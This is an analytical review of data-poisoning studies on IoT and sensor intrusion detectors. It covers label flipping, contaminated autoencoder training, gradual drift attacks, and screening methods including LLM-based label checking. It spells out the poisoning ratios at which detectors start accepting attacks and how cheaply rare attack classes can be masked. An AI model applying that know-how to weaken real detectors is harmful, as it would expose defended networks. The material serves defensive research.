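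Dunn and colleagues trained four kinds of model. The first was a random forest of 150 decision trees, which vote on the answer. Each tree is a flowchart of questions about the features. The second was a gradient boosting machine, which builds 100 trees one after another so that each corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The third was naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier that treats the features as unrelated. The fourth was a neural network with two hidden layers of 15 units.

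For the poisoned versions, the team flipped 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels, in both directions, and kept the model settings the same throughout. The table gives figures for the most accurate model at each rate. Dashes mark values that the paper's text doesn't state.

| Labels flipped | ToN_IoT: accuracy | Detection rate | False positive rate | UNSW-NB15: accuracy | Detection rate | False positive rate |
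|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.985% | – | 0.5% or less | 98.9% | 99.4% | 2% |
| 5% | 95.1% | 91.3% | 2.8% | 93.9% | 96.9% | – |
| 10% | 90.0% | – | – | 88.9% | 94.5% | 21.4% |
| 20% | 79.9% | 68.3% | – | 78.8% | 89.3% | 37.5% |
| 30% | 69.5% | 56.5% | 20.2% | 68.9% | 85.1% | 52.4% |

With up to 20% of labels flipped, the random forest, the boosting machine and the neural network generally stayed within a percentage point of one another. Naive Bayes was less stable. On ToN_IoT, its accuracy rose from 88.4% to 91.3% when 5% of the labels were wrong, then fell to 86.9%, 77.7% and finally 51.2% as more were flipped. At 30%, it flagged 91.2% of attacks but also 80.1% of benign traffic.

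Dunn and colleagues conclude that none of the models is robust to any amount of poison. They write that with 5% of the labels flipped, 9% of attacks on the ToN_IoT network already go undetected, which makes the detector unfit for use. In the abstract, they say the damage becomes severe at 30% or more, but in the discussion they put the threshold at 20%, because the false positive rate jumps after that. They tested nothing between 20% and 30% or above 30%, so the experiment couldn't have located a threshold precisely.

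The two collections also allow a rough test of the paper's main conclusion, that performance drops if the number of normal observations is "not significantly larger than the poisoned data". ToN_IoT at a 10% poisoning rate has about 6.5 normal training records for each poisoned one, and UNSW-NB15 at 5% has about 6.4. Despite these similar ratios, accuracy fell by 10 points on ToN_IoT and by 5 on UNSW-NB15, so the loss followed the poisoning rate. The team never varied the number of normal records while holding the poison constant, and they left screening to future work.

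### Scoring against flipped labels

Suppose a detector is perfect, but 20% of the labels used to score it are wrong. It will disagree with those labels, so its measured accuracy will be 80%. In general, a perfect detector's measured accuracy is one minus the fraction of labels flipped. The best models on ToN_IoT scored almost exactly that.

Dunn and colleagues don't say whether any of the labels they used for scoring were flipped. They describe separate test sets, but also ten-fold cross-validation, in which the software divides one data set into ten parts and scores each part with a model trained on the other nine. If they ran this on the poisoned training set, some of the scoring labels were wrong too. The calculations below aren't in the paper, but they use its published figures to test this possibility.

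Flipping 20% of the labels across the whole of ToN_IoT leaves about 128,800 of the 161,043 attacks correctly labeled and marks 60,000 of the 300,000 normal records as attacks. A perfect detector flags the 128,800 and passes the 60,000, so its measured detection rate is 128,800/188,800, or 68.2%. It also correctly flags the 32,200 attacks now labeled normal, which count as false alarms among the 272,200 records with that label, so its measured false positive rate is 11.8%.

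If *q* is the true share of attacks and *p* the flip rate, a perfect detector will show

detection rate = *q*(1 − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*)

false positive rate = *qp* / (*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)).

| Data and flip rate | Detection rate, perfect detector | Detection rate, reported | False positive rate, perfect detector | False positive rate, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToN_IoT, 5% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
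| ToN_IoT, 20% | 68.2% | 68.3% | 11.8% | – |
| ToN_IoT, 30% | 55.6% | 56.5% | 18.7% | 20.2% |
| UNSW-NB15, 5% | 97.6% | 96.9% | 10.1% | – |
| UNSW-NB15, 10% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 19.1% | 21.4% |
| UNSW-NB15, 20% | 89.5% | 89.3% | 34.8% | 37.5% |
| UNSW-NB15, 30% | 83.3% | 85.1% | 47.7% | 52.4% |

The match is close, especially on ToN_IoT. The remaining gap on UNSW-NB15 comes partly from assuming a perfect detector. Before any poisoning, the random forest had a detection rate of 99.4% and a false positive rate of 2%. With those figures, the expected detection and false positive rates become 94.6% and 20.6% at 10% poisoning, and 89.2% and 35.9% at 20%.

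The calculation also explains why poisoning seemed to lower the detection rate on ToN_IoT but raise false alarms on UNSW-NB15. Most of ToN_IoT is normal traffic, so flipping creates many false "attack" labels, and a good detector that treats this traffic as normal is scored as missing attacks. In UNSW-NB15, which is mostly attacks, many attacks get relabeled "normal", and detecting them counts as a false alarm. Dunn and colleagues instead interpret the false alarms as a sign that the models had begun to label more traffic as attacks. If this explanation is right, the 9% of attacks that go undetected at 5% poisoning are mostly normal traffic with the wrong label.

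The reported detection rates don't fit a model that memorised its training labels, though such a model would also have an accuracy of one minus the flip rate. At a 20% flip rate, it would repeat the wrong labels on similar new records and misclassify about 20% of them, even when scored against correct labels. Its detection rate would be 80% and its false positive rate 20% on both collections. The reported detection rates were 68% on ToN_IoT and 89% on UNSW-NB15.

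A second check doesn't depend on how good the detector is. If a share *s* of the scored records carries the label "attack", then

accuracy = *s* × detection rate + (1 − *s*) × (1 − false positive rate).

The paper reports the other three quantities for several models, which is enough to solve the equation for *s*. For the random forest on ToN_IoT with 30% of the labels flipped, 0.695 = 0.565*s* + 0.798(1 − *s*), so *s* is 44%. The true share of attacks is 35%, but the flips raise the labelled share to 44%.

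| Data, flip rate and model | Labelled share of attacks implied by the reported scores | Share with correct labels | Share with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToN_IoT, 20%, naive Bayes | 41.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| ToN_IoT, 30%, random forest | 44.2% | 34.9% | 44.0% |
| ToN_IoT, 30%, naive Bayes | 43.9% | 34.9% | 44.0% |
| UNSW-NB15, 10%, random forest | 64.8% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| UNSW-NB15, 20%, random forest | 60.8% | 68.1% | 60.8% |
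| UNSW-NB15, 30%, neural network | 56.8% | 68.1% | 57.2% |

The implied shares match the flipped labels to within half a percentage point, about as closely as the paper's rounding allows. The last two columns for UNSW-NB15 use the training set. Its separate test set is 55% attacks, which wouldn't produce the implied 65% and 61% with either correct or flipped labels. The scores therefore probably come from cross-validation on the poisoned training data. The paper names a public code repository, and the scoring script would show whether they do.

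If the scoring labels were flipped, it is possible to work backwards to the accuracy on correct labels. A detector with true accuracy *A* agrees with a correct label with probability *A* and with a flipped one with probability 1 − *A*. Its measured accuracy is therefore *A*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *A*)*p*, and

*A* = (measured accuracy − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*).

For the random forest on ToN_IoT at 30%, this gives (0.695 − 0.3)/0.4, or 98.8%. The best models at 5%, 10% and 20% reach 99.8% or higher. On UNSW-NB15, the random forest's true accuracy would be 98.8% at 5%, 98.6% at 10% and 98.0% at 20%, compared with 98.9% without poison. So even with 2.3 clean records per poisoned one, the best detector on ToN_IoT would have lost about one point of accuracy instead of 30. This is what the theory predicts for random flips and hundreds of thousands of records.

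Reporting both scores would have avoided the ambiguity. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024), which covers noise rates from 0 to 60%, measures test accuracy against the true labels and reports accuracy on the noisy training labels separately.

Flipped scoring labels don't fully explain the results for naive Bayes. On ToN_IoT, naive Bayes would have a corrected accuracy of about 96% with 5%, 10% or 20% of labels flipped, higher than its 88.4% on clean data, and there is no obvious reason why wrong labels should help. With 30% flipped, its corrected accuracy falls to 53%, and the same correction gives an impossible detection rate of 105%, so random flips in the scoring labels can't be the only cause at that level.

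The collapse may be due to the choice of cut-off, the score above which the model labels traffic an attack. The team used H2O, a machine learning package that by default chooses the cut-off with the highest F1, the combination of precision and detection rate described earlier. When 30% of ToN_IoT's labels are wrong, a perfect detector has an F1 of only 0.620. Naive Bayes got 0.621 by flagging almost everything, so maximising F1 on these labels would not favour the better detector. The same effect could explain why the boosting machine's false positive rate was 25.2% with 30% of labels flipped, well above the 18.7% expected of a perfect detector. The paper doesn't say which cut-off the team used, so this is only a guess. If it is right, the apparent threshold between 20% and 30% was also partly a product of the scoring.

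### Neural networks scored on clean labels

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017), an older study of images, measured how much random label noise a network can tolerate when the test labels are correct. The study kept the number of correctly labelled images fixed and added increasing numbers of images with random labels. On handwritten digits, the best network reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every clean one. Because some random labels are right by chance, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all had been random. On CIFAR-10, a network exceeded 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every clean one.

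This is far more noise than in the IoT experiment. With two classes, a random label is right half the time, so flipping 30% of the labels is equivalent to randomly labeling 60% of the records and leaving 40% alone, or 1.5 random labels per clean one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the digits have ten classes, which raises the share of wrong labels a learner can tolerate.

The number of clean examples mattered as well as the ratio. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, the network needed about 2,000 clean images when there were ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Rolnick and colleagues found that the number of clean examples needed grows slightly faster than linearly with the noise. Angluin and Laird's formula for two classes predicts similar growth. With *k* random labels per clean one, the total amount of data has to grow with (1 + *k*)², and the clean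 part with 1 + *k*. Going from *k* = 10 to *k* = 50 therefore multiplies the clean data required by 4.6, compared with about five for the network.

Some experiments may find noise more harmful than others because they corrupt part of a fixed data set, so every wrong label also removes a correct one. Rolnick and colleagues separated the two effects and found that losing correct examples did more harm than adding wrong ones. This agrees with the worst-case theory, in which tampering with existing examples does more damage than injecting new ones.

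Training adjusts a network after each small batch of examples. Random labels push it in all directions and roughly cancel out, while correct labels push it the same way each time. Larger batches cancel more of the noise, and the team confirmed that they made training more robust. Smaller steps also worked better as noise increased, so the team tried several step sizes at each noise level and kept the best. Dunn and colleagues kept their settings fixed, which could put a poisoned model at some disadvantage even when it is scored on clean data.

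With 20 noisy labels per clean one, Rolnick and colleagues also biased the wrong labels towards particular classes. The network still did about as well as with random noise, as long as the correct label remained the most common by a small margin. The architecture mattered more. A perceptron, the simplest kind of network, fell to 40% accuracy on the digits with 100 random labels per clean one. Rolnick and colleagues also assume that nobody chooses the wrong labels to do harm, so their results are little evidence of how a network would perform against a deliberate attacker.

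### IoT studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent IoT experiments cover more data sets and more kinds of poison, but few of them measure what happens as the poisoning rate changes. The widest comparison is by Wulnye and colleagues, who trained a random forest, a boosting machine, a neural network and logistic regression, which is a simple linear classifier. They used three collections of IoT data:

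- CICIoT2023, with over a million records of traffic from 105 devices and 33 types of attack.
- Edge-IIoTset, with about 2.2 million records from industrial devices and 14 types of attack.
- N-BaIoT, with about a million records from devices infected with the Mirai and Bashlite botnets.

Label flipping did the most damage of the four kinds of poisoning tested, lowering accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression and the neural network lost the most accuracy, while the two tree-based models lost less, though still a notable amount. Injecting records with extreme values hurt logistic regression and the neural network on CICIoT2023 but hardly affected the tree-based models on the other datasets. Changing features so that malicious traffic resembled normal traffic also did harm mainly on CICIoT2023. Synthetic outliers, invented records with abnormal statistics, had the smallest effect.

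Wulnye and colleagues don't report any poisoning rates, so the 40% loss could have happened at 19 clean records per poisoned one or at 1 to 1. They also don't say whether the test labels stayed clean. But flipped test labels would lower the measured accuracy of every good model by about the same amount, so they can't easily explain why logistic regression and the neural network lost so much more than the trees. The size of the losses is therefore uncertain, but the difference between models is probably real.

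Accuracy was also a poor guide to the detectors' quality on CICIoT2023 before any poisoning. The random forest had an accuracy of 99.3% but an F1 of only 74.2%, as one would expect if it did well on the common types of traffic and badly on some of the rare ones. Poison that stopped it from detecting a rare class at all might barely change its accuracy.

*FortiNIDS*, a study of intrusion detectors for smart cities, states its poisoning rates and uses a separate test set. One of its attacks, which the paper describes as a worst-case stress test, corrupts half the training records, with up to 90% label flips. Another relabels 30% of the benign records as malicious. Each attack is run at only one rate, so the experiment can't show how the damage grows as the rate rises.

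*Online AutoML* tests five detectors that learn continuously from a stream of IoT traffic, with 0%, 40% or 100% of the labels flipped. The test labels evidently stayed clean, because accuracy fell to about 6% when all the training labels were wrong. If the test labels had been flipped too, the detectors' wrong predictions would have matched them and accuracy would have stayed high.

| Detector | No flips | 40% flipped | 100% flipped |
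|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| Adaptive random forest | 94.2% | 83.9% | 5.8% |
| Streaming random patches | 93.6% | 28.6% | 5.5% |
| Leveraging bagging | 89.8% | 19.1% | 5.8% |

The Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as records arrive, appears completely immune to 40% poison, apparently because it learned only which class was more common. If 94.2% of the test records belong to one class, a detector that always predicts that class will have an accuracy of 94.2%, a precision of 0.942², or 88.7%, and an F1 of 91.4%, with precision and F1 averaged over the two classes by their size. The tree's reported scores are 94.2%, 88.8% and 91.4%, so it apparently had no ability to tell the classes apart that poison could damage. Flipping 40% of the labels at random doesn't change which class is more common, but flipping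 all of them does.

The collapse of two detectors at 40% wrong labels is harder to explain, because the correct label was still the more common one and a good learner with enough data should have learned it. Streaming detectors update with every record and may not average over enough records for the errors to cancel. *Online AutoML* also warns that wrong labels can look like a real change in the traffic and make a detector discard what it has learned. A monitor for such changes raised no alarms for leveraging bagging on clean labels and 15 when 40% were wrong, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

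### Clean scoring outside IoT

Experiments in neighbouring fields vary the flip rate in smaller steps. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (Bhargava and Stamp, 2025) trained ten models to sort 8,054 samples of Windows malware into seven families, with between 10% and 100% of the labels flipped at random. The accuracy of a support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible gap, hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels were wrong. A neural network did slightly better. One passage in the paper places the flips in the test set, but a model couldn't keep an accuracy of about 96% if 60% of the test labels were wrong, so those labels must have been clean.

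A detector can tolerate 60% flipped labels here because there are seven families, which puts the limit for evenly spread flips at 86%. For a detector that only separates attacks from normal traffic, the limit is 50%.

The random forest did worst in that comparison, and its accuracy fell almost in a straight line as the flip rate increased. This contradicts the IoT results of Wulnye and colleagues, as well as a study of two sets of small images. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) flipped 5 to 20% of the labels in those sets and found that the random forest was stable, while two linear classifiers suffered most. A plausible reason for the disagreement is tree depth. A tree without a depth limit can keep splitting until it has memorised individual wrong labels, and voting among many trees only partly repairs this. It is therefore hard to judge a model's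 robustness from its type without knowing its settings and the data.

The image results also indicate how much moderate flipping actually harms a model. Logistic regression on handwritten digits lost 2.4 points of accuracy at a flip rate of 5%, and 7.1 points at 20%. If 20% of the labels used for scoring had been flipped, measured accuracy would have fallen by about 18 points even with no change in the model.

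### Flips in one direction

All these experiments flip labels more or less at random, but an attacker who wants malicious traffic to pass will relabel only attacks. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested this on an intrusion detector built for quantum computers. The detector's training data contained 1,134 attack records. Relabelling 56 (5%) or 113 (10%) of them as benign had no measurable effect, and the detector still recognised every attack in the test set. When 170 (15%) were relabelled, it missed 38.7% of the attacks in the test set.

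The jump is steeper than the theory suggests. With 15% of attacks relabelled as normal, a good learner should still block traffic that is more than 59% likely to be an attack, compared with 50% when the labels are clean. The detector may have been unstable. When it was trained on clean data from five random starting points, its accuracy averaged 85.5%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. That is too much variation for the results to establish a threshold between 10% and 15%, but they show that a detector can fail badly even when clean records greatly outnumber poisoned ones.

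An even smaller amount of poison was enough in *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which flipped labels for a system that recognises vehicles by their sound. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the training set, caused the system to misclassify 95.7% of trucks as cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Flipping four times as many labels did not raise the misclassification rate for trucks and lowered overall accuracy by just over a percentage point.

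Overall accuracy hardly changed because trucks are rare. If a class makes up a share *b* of the data, misclassifying all of it can lower overall accuracy by at most *b*, which is about 3 percentage points for trucks. The ratio of clean to poisoned examples in the whole training set, 199 to 1, is misleading for the same reason. Only about 290 of the roughly 9,600 examples were trucks, and the attacker had relabelled about one in six of them, leaving only about five clean trucks for each poisoned one. The correct label should still have had a comfortable majority, so the model did much worse than the best possible learner.

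Some classes in intrusion data are rarer still, such as shellcode attacks, in which the attacker gets a device to run a small piece of malicious code. The UNSW-NB15 training set contains 1,133 records of them, or 0.6% of the set, according to *A Review of Various Datasets for Machine Learning Algorithm-Based Intrusion Detection System* (2025). Relabelling one in six of these records would take about 190 changes, a poisoning rate of 0.1%. If a detector then missed every shellcode attack, its accuracy on similar data would fall by at most about 0.6 percentage points.

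## Experiments that screen IoT and sensor data

The label-flipping experiments trained detectors on both normal traffic and attacks. Many IoT detectors instead learn only what normal traffic looks like and flag whatever differs from it. They have no labels to flip, so poisoning them means getting attack traffic into their "normal" training set, which researchers usually call contamination. Contamination can be accidental. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026) notes that IoT training traffic often comes from routers and gateways already in use, so an unnoticed attack during collection ends up in the training data.

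### How a detector learns to accept attacks

A common detector of this kind is the autoencoder, a neural network whose encoder compresses each record *x* into a few numbers and whose decoder rebuilds the record from them. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², where *x̂* is the rebuilt record. Because a few numbers can't hold every detail, the network learns the regularities of its training data, such as more packets meaning more bytes. Records that break these patterns have larger errors, and the detector flags any record whose error is above a cut-off.

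Contamination can also lead the network to learn the attacks' patterns. Suppose normal traffic's packet rate has a standard deviation of *s*, but its port count never changes. Port scans have the same packet rates, but their port count differs from the normal one by 4*s*. A linear autoencoder that keeps one number per record will keep whichever feature varies more. The variance of the packet rate is *s*², and the variance that scans add to the port count is *e*(1 − *e*)(4*s*)², where *e* is the poisoning rate. At 5% poisoning, the packet rate still varies more, so the autoencoder rebuilds every record with roughly the normal port count, and scans have large errors. Above 6.7%, or fewer than 14 clean records per poisoned one, the autoencoder keeps the port count instead. It then rebuilds the scans' port counts perfectly and can't tell scans from normal traffic.

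In this example, only the ratio matters, not the number of scans. More extreme attacks also take over at lower ratios, and at a distance of 8*s*, 1.6% is enough. Real autoencoders keep more numbers and can learn curved patterns, so their performance should decline more gradually.

The cut-off can fail even if the network learns nothing from the attacks. Suppose the defender flags any record whose error exceeds that of 95% of the training records. If 12% of the training records are attack traffic and have the largest errors, the cut-off falls among the attacks, and 7 in 12 of them go unflagged.

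### Tests on contaminated network traffic

In *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, Nkashama, Masakuna and colleagues (2024) trained six deep-learning detectors on normal traffic mixed with 0%, 5%, 8% or 12% attack records. These are shares of the whole training set, so 12% means about seven clean records per poisoned one. The team kept the test mix the same for every setting and averaged 20 runs for each.

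They also tried a repair. An ordinary autoencoder can place its compressed records anywhere, so the team added a penalty for distance from a common centre *c*:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*z* − *c*‖²

Here *z* is the compressed record and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The network learns the centre, *c*, during training. The penalty is meant to pack normal records tightly around the centre, so that the scattered attacks remain hard to rebuild.

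The table gives F1 scores at 0% and 12% contamination, with attacks as the positive class. NSL-KDD is a revised version of KDDCUP, and both are old benchmarks. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 contains more recent attacks.

| Detector | KDDCUP | NSL-KDD | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 93.8 → 69.9 | 94.2 → 81.3 | 60.2 → 23.4 |
| Autoencoder with centre | 94.7 → 93.3 | 92.4 → 91.8 | 63.0 → 42.0 |
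| DUAD (autoencoder that reselects its data) | 96.8 → 91.3 | 92.6 → 78.7 | 57.3 → 43.3 |
| DUAD with centre | 97.6 → 91.0 | 92.4 → 91.5 | 67.5 → 43.7 |
| DAGMM (estimates density) | 93.8 → 40.7 | 86.0 → 77.7 | 41.7 → 15.9 |
| ALAD (generative) | 94.7 → 82.6 | 89.4 → 83.7 | 49.5 → 35.0 |
| DSEBM (energy-based) | 96.7 → 92.5 | 93.4 → 78.5 | 32.9 → 31.8 |
| NeuTraLAD (self-supervised) | 93.7 → 81.7 | 94.4 → 82.1 | 61.7 → 24.8 |

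The repair nearly eliminated the ordinary autoencoder's loss on the two older benchmarks but not on the newer one, where Nkashama and colleagues found that some attacks overlap heavily with normal traffic. When attacks look like normal traffic, packing normal records together packs the attacks in with them. At 12% contamination, adding the centre to DUAD clearly improved its F1 only on NSL-KDD. On the CICIoT2023 collection, NeuTraLAD did best on clean data, with an F1 of 85.2%, but its F1 fell by over 30% at 12% contamination, more than it did for the versions with a centre.

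DUAD comes closest to a screen. It periodically clusters its training data and keeps only the clusters that vary least. The study didn't measure how much of the contamination this removed.

The team chose the cut-offs using labelled test records, which a defender without labelled attacks wouldn't have. They say they picked the cut-off with the best F1, but the results on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 cast doubt on this. If 17% of the test records were attacks, as in the whole collection, flagging every record would give an F1 of 29%. Three detectors scored lower than that at 12% contamination, so poor cut-offs may explain part of their loss.

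### Industrial sensors

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, using sensor data from SWaT, a water treatment testbed. They trained 11 detectors on normal records plus attack records equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean data. They chose the attack records either at random or by how close they were to the average of the normal data. In a third version, they instead added mild noise to some normal records, which did comparatively little harm.

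Detectors that compare a record with its nearest neighbours suffered most from the added attacks, likely because a few similar attack records in the training set are enough to give a new attack close neighbours. The effect may be exaggerated because the team split the pooled records into training and test sets without keeping them in time order, so the test set probably included near-copies of the added attack records. At the 10% setting, the training data contained about 27,700 of the 38,200 attack records available for training.

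Isolation forests, support vector machines and detectors based on principal component analysis (PCA), the method behind the subspace screen, were relatively stable. Neural networks were in between. Ozbek and colleagues found that a detector's performance on clean data didn't predict its robustness.

PCA did well in Ozbek and colleagues' test, but in 2009 Rubinstein and colleagues showed that an attacker can distort PCA-based detectors by shifting what they learn as normal. Ozbek and colleagues' test was milder because they didn't design their contamination against any particular detector.

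### Gradual poisoning

The 2009 work is the classic experiment on gradual poisoning, the "boiling frog" attack. The thermometer example shows why patience helps the attacker. Suppose a defender accepts readings up to three standard deviations above last week's average, then recalculates both figures from the accepted readings. Clean readings average 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, so the first limit is 26. Each week the attacker sends readings just below the current limit, which raises both the average and the standard deviation. At a steady poisoning rate of *e*, the limit settles at

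20 + 6/√(1 − 10*e*).

At 5% poison, the limit stops rising at 28.5 degrees. At 10%, the formula has no finite value and the limit keeps rising. After 11 rounds, the screen accepts a reading of 40 degrees, which was ten standard deviations too high at the start. The critical ratio of clean to poisoned data is 9 to 1, the same as for the three-sigma rule on a single contaminated data set. Keeping the original limit of 26 degrees would stop the drift, but it would also reject readings that had risen for legitimate reasons, such as summer.

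### Stronger traces and distorted standards

More poison makes an attack easier to detect but makes the poisoned readings harder to identify, because it distorts any standard that the defender computes from the same data. In a set of 1,000 thermometer readings with poison at 40 degrees, 1% poison raises the average by 0.2 degrees, about three times its usual random error. At 10%, the average is 2 degrees too high, or 32 times the random error, so a defender who knows the true average will easily detect the attack. But the z-score of each poisoned reading, measured against the contaminated data, falls from 7.0 at 1% poison to 2.9 at 10%.

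*An Effective Approach to Detect Label Noise* (Abrishami, 2022) screens IoT traffic for randomly flipped labels using a decision tree trained on data that contains those labels. The tree sorts similar records into groups called leaves, and the screen treats any label in the minority within its leaf as suspect. If leaves can contain a single record, the tree fits every wrong label and nothing looks suspect. As with the neighbour check, when 30% of labels are flipped, the majority label among five similar records is often wrong, but among a hundred it almost never is. The screen therefore uses larger leaves when there is more noise.

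In one version, a random forest trained on the majority records then votes on the suspect records. A security expert reviews the records with close votes, and the program relabels the rest. At best, the screen found 98% of the wrong labels, and that result depended on an expert whose answers were always right.

Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, clean contaminated "normal" data without knowing the poisoning rate. They train an autoencoder briefly and track how closely it reconstructs each record from one round to the next. This closeness tends to change in unusual ways for attacks, so the method removes records whose patterns of change have few close neighbours. Across eight detectors and ten data sets, cleaning raised F1 by an average of 11.2% and removed up to 100% of the contamination. Masakuna and colleagues treat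 every anomaly as harmful, so the method may also discard rare but legitimate traffic. A large group of similar attacks could also have enough neighbours to pass.

### PoisonCatcher

*PoisonCatcher* (Shuai, Tan and colleagues, 2024) concerns industrial IoT systems in which each device adds random noise to its readings before sending them. This technique, local differential privacy, lets the collector estimate averages without learning individual values. It also hides poison, because a strange reading may just be noise. The paper considers three attacks: falsifying a reading before the noise is added, tampering with the rules for adding noise, and altering the noisy result.

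Three detectors first look for measured quantities, such as temperature, that are under attack:

- The similarity detector checks whether a quantity's average falls outside its range in clean historical data, with an allowance for the privacy noise.
- The correlation detector checks whether quantities that used to move together still do.
- The stability detector tracks how the deviations found by the other two change over time, because an attacker struggles to keep a false signal steady.

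A random forest then identifies the poisoned sources from statistics such as averages and variances, which are computed from repeated random samples to make small biases easier to detect.

The main score is F2, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* but gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

Poison is the positive class here, so recall is the share of poison caught. A useless screen can get a high F2 when much of the data is poison. Flagging everything gives an F2 of 0.21 at 5% poison, 0.63 at 25% and 0.83 at 50%.

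Against falsified readings, the similarity detector's F2 stayed below 0.25 until the attack affected more than 25% of the data. The noise allowance probably explains this. Shuai and colleagues set it to

√2 *w* / (*ε*√(*n*(1 − *δ*))),

where *w* is the width of the data's range, *ε* the privacy budget (a smaller budget means more noise), *n* the number of devices and *δ* the confidence level. They scaled the data to run from −1 to 1 and used *ε* = 1 and *δ* = 0.95. If the 56 countries in their data count as devices, the allowance is 1.7. Changing a quarter of the readings by the maximum of 2 moves the average by only 0.5. With 5,600 devices the allowance would be 0.17, so the absolute amount of data can matter even when the poisoning rate stays the same.

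At a poisoning rate of 3%, the stability detector caught the same attack with an F2 of 0.95 for five of the ten quantities and about 0.76 for the others. For tampered noise rules, its F2 reached 0.92 at 8% for quantities with continuous values, but averaged about 0.74 for those with discrete values. These scores measure how well it detected attacked quantities, not individual poisoned readings. They are hard to judge without knowing what share of cases were attacks, because flagging every case would score 0.77 if that share were 40%.

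The similarity detector's scores generally rose with the poisoning rate because more poison leaves a stronger trace. Its standard comes from clean historical data, so the poison can't distort it. The random forest without the special statistics did worse as poison increased, losing up to 43% of its F2. This suggests that the poison distorted its standard, although the paper doesn't establish the cause. With those statistics, its F2 stayed above 0.907 at every poisoning rate up to 50%.

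Shuai and colleagues don't report a false removal rate, but their F2 scores put limits on it. At 5% poison, F2 was about 0.993, so the method caught at least 99.1% of the poison and wrongly removed at most 0.2% of the clean data. At 50% poison, F2 was 0.907, so the catch rate could be as low as 88.6%, or the false removal rate as high as 51%. The test used world weather data, not industrial data. The method needs clean historical data, as well as labelled examples of poisoned sources to train the random forest.

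### Language models and wearable sensors

A language model can check a record against general knowledge from its training. Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini short stretches of motion data from phones and watches, each labelled with an activity such as walking or sitting. The prompt told the model to act as an expert, reason step by step, decide whether the label was poisoned and, if so, supply the correct one. The framework is also meant to repair sensor readings, but the experiments tested only flipped labels.

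The paper gives the usual formula for detection accuracy, (TP + TN) divided by all cases, but swaps the definitions of true and false negatives. Taken literally, the formula then counts missed poison as correct. The experiments instead measure the catch rate, the share of poisoned samples that the model flagged. The team tested only poisoned samples, so a model that called everything poisoned would score 100%, and the results don't show how many clean samples these models would have flagged.

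| Model, no examples in the prompt | Catch rate on the three data sets | Share of caught labels repaired correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90%, 83%, 97% | 20%, 28%, 13% |
| Gemini | 90%, 93%, 97% | 26%, 32%, 16% |
| GPT-4 | 100%, 97%, 100% | 97%, 90%, 83% |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini did little better than guessing. Each data set has six activities, so a program that picked one at random would disagree with the recorded label 83% of the time. It would "catch" 83% of the flipped labels, but it would also flag 83% of the clean samples. It would choose the right label for 20% of the flipped labels it caught. GPT-4 chose the right label far more often than that.

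Relabelling flagged samples incorrectly can undo the benefit of detecting most of the poison. On the third data set, GPT-3.5's relabelling left 87% of the poisoned samples with a wrong label, whereas deleting the flagged samples would have left 3%. Any clean sample the model wrongly relabels also adds an error to the training data.

With three labelled examples per activity in the prompt, all three models caught and corrected every flipped label. Those examples act as a small trusted set. Each data set had only 30 combinations of true and false label, and 30 successes in a row could still happen with a true catch rate of about 90%. The models are several generations old, so newer ones may do better without examples.

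The experiments don't show either effect of the poisoning rate, because the model judges each sample separately. Other poisoned samples neither help it detect poison nor distort its standard for judging, as long as the examples in the prompt are clean. Mithsara and colleagues didn't train an activity recogniser on the repaired data.

### Screening on each device with FLIFRA

In federated learning, the server never sees the devices' training records, so *FLIFRA* (Anley, Genovese and colleagues) screens them on each device with an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at a random value of a random feature. Unusual records end up alone after fewer splits. If clean temperatures range from 14 to 26 and one reading is 40, the first random split separates it 54% of the time. A hundred poisoned readings around 40 would end up on the same side of that split and take many more splits to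 separate from one another, so a group of poisoned records can look less unusual than a single one.

As a second check, the server measures how far each device's update lies from the median update and gives the device a reputation based on its record so far. It gives more weight to updates from devices with better reputations and ignores devices whose reputations fall below a threshold.

Anley and colleagues report a catch rate above 95% and a false alarm rate below 3% when the screen removed the most unusual 5% of records. When it removed 1%, the rates were about 85% and below 1%. It is unclear what these rates measure. A device with no poison would still lose about 5% of its records at the 5% setting, so a false alarm rate below 3% seems too low if most devices are honest. If half of a device's records were poisoned, removing 5% could catch at most a tenth of the poisoned ones. They also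 assume that the attacker fully controls the compromised devices, so the attacker could switch off the screen on those devices.

None of the three methods comes with a full set of figures for any one experiment.

| Method and setting | Poisoning rate | Catch rate | False removal rate | Model trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonCatcher | 5% | at least 99.1%, from F2 | at most 0.2%, from F2 | not reported |
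| PoisonCatcher | 50% | at least 88.6%, from F2 | at most 51%, from F2 | not reported |
| GPT-4, no examples | only poisoned samples tested | 97–100% | not measured | not measured |
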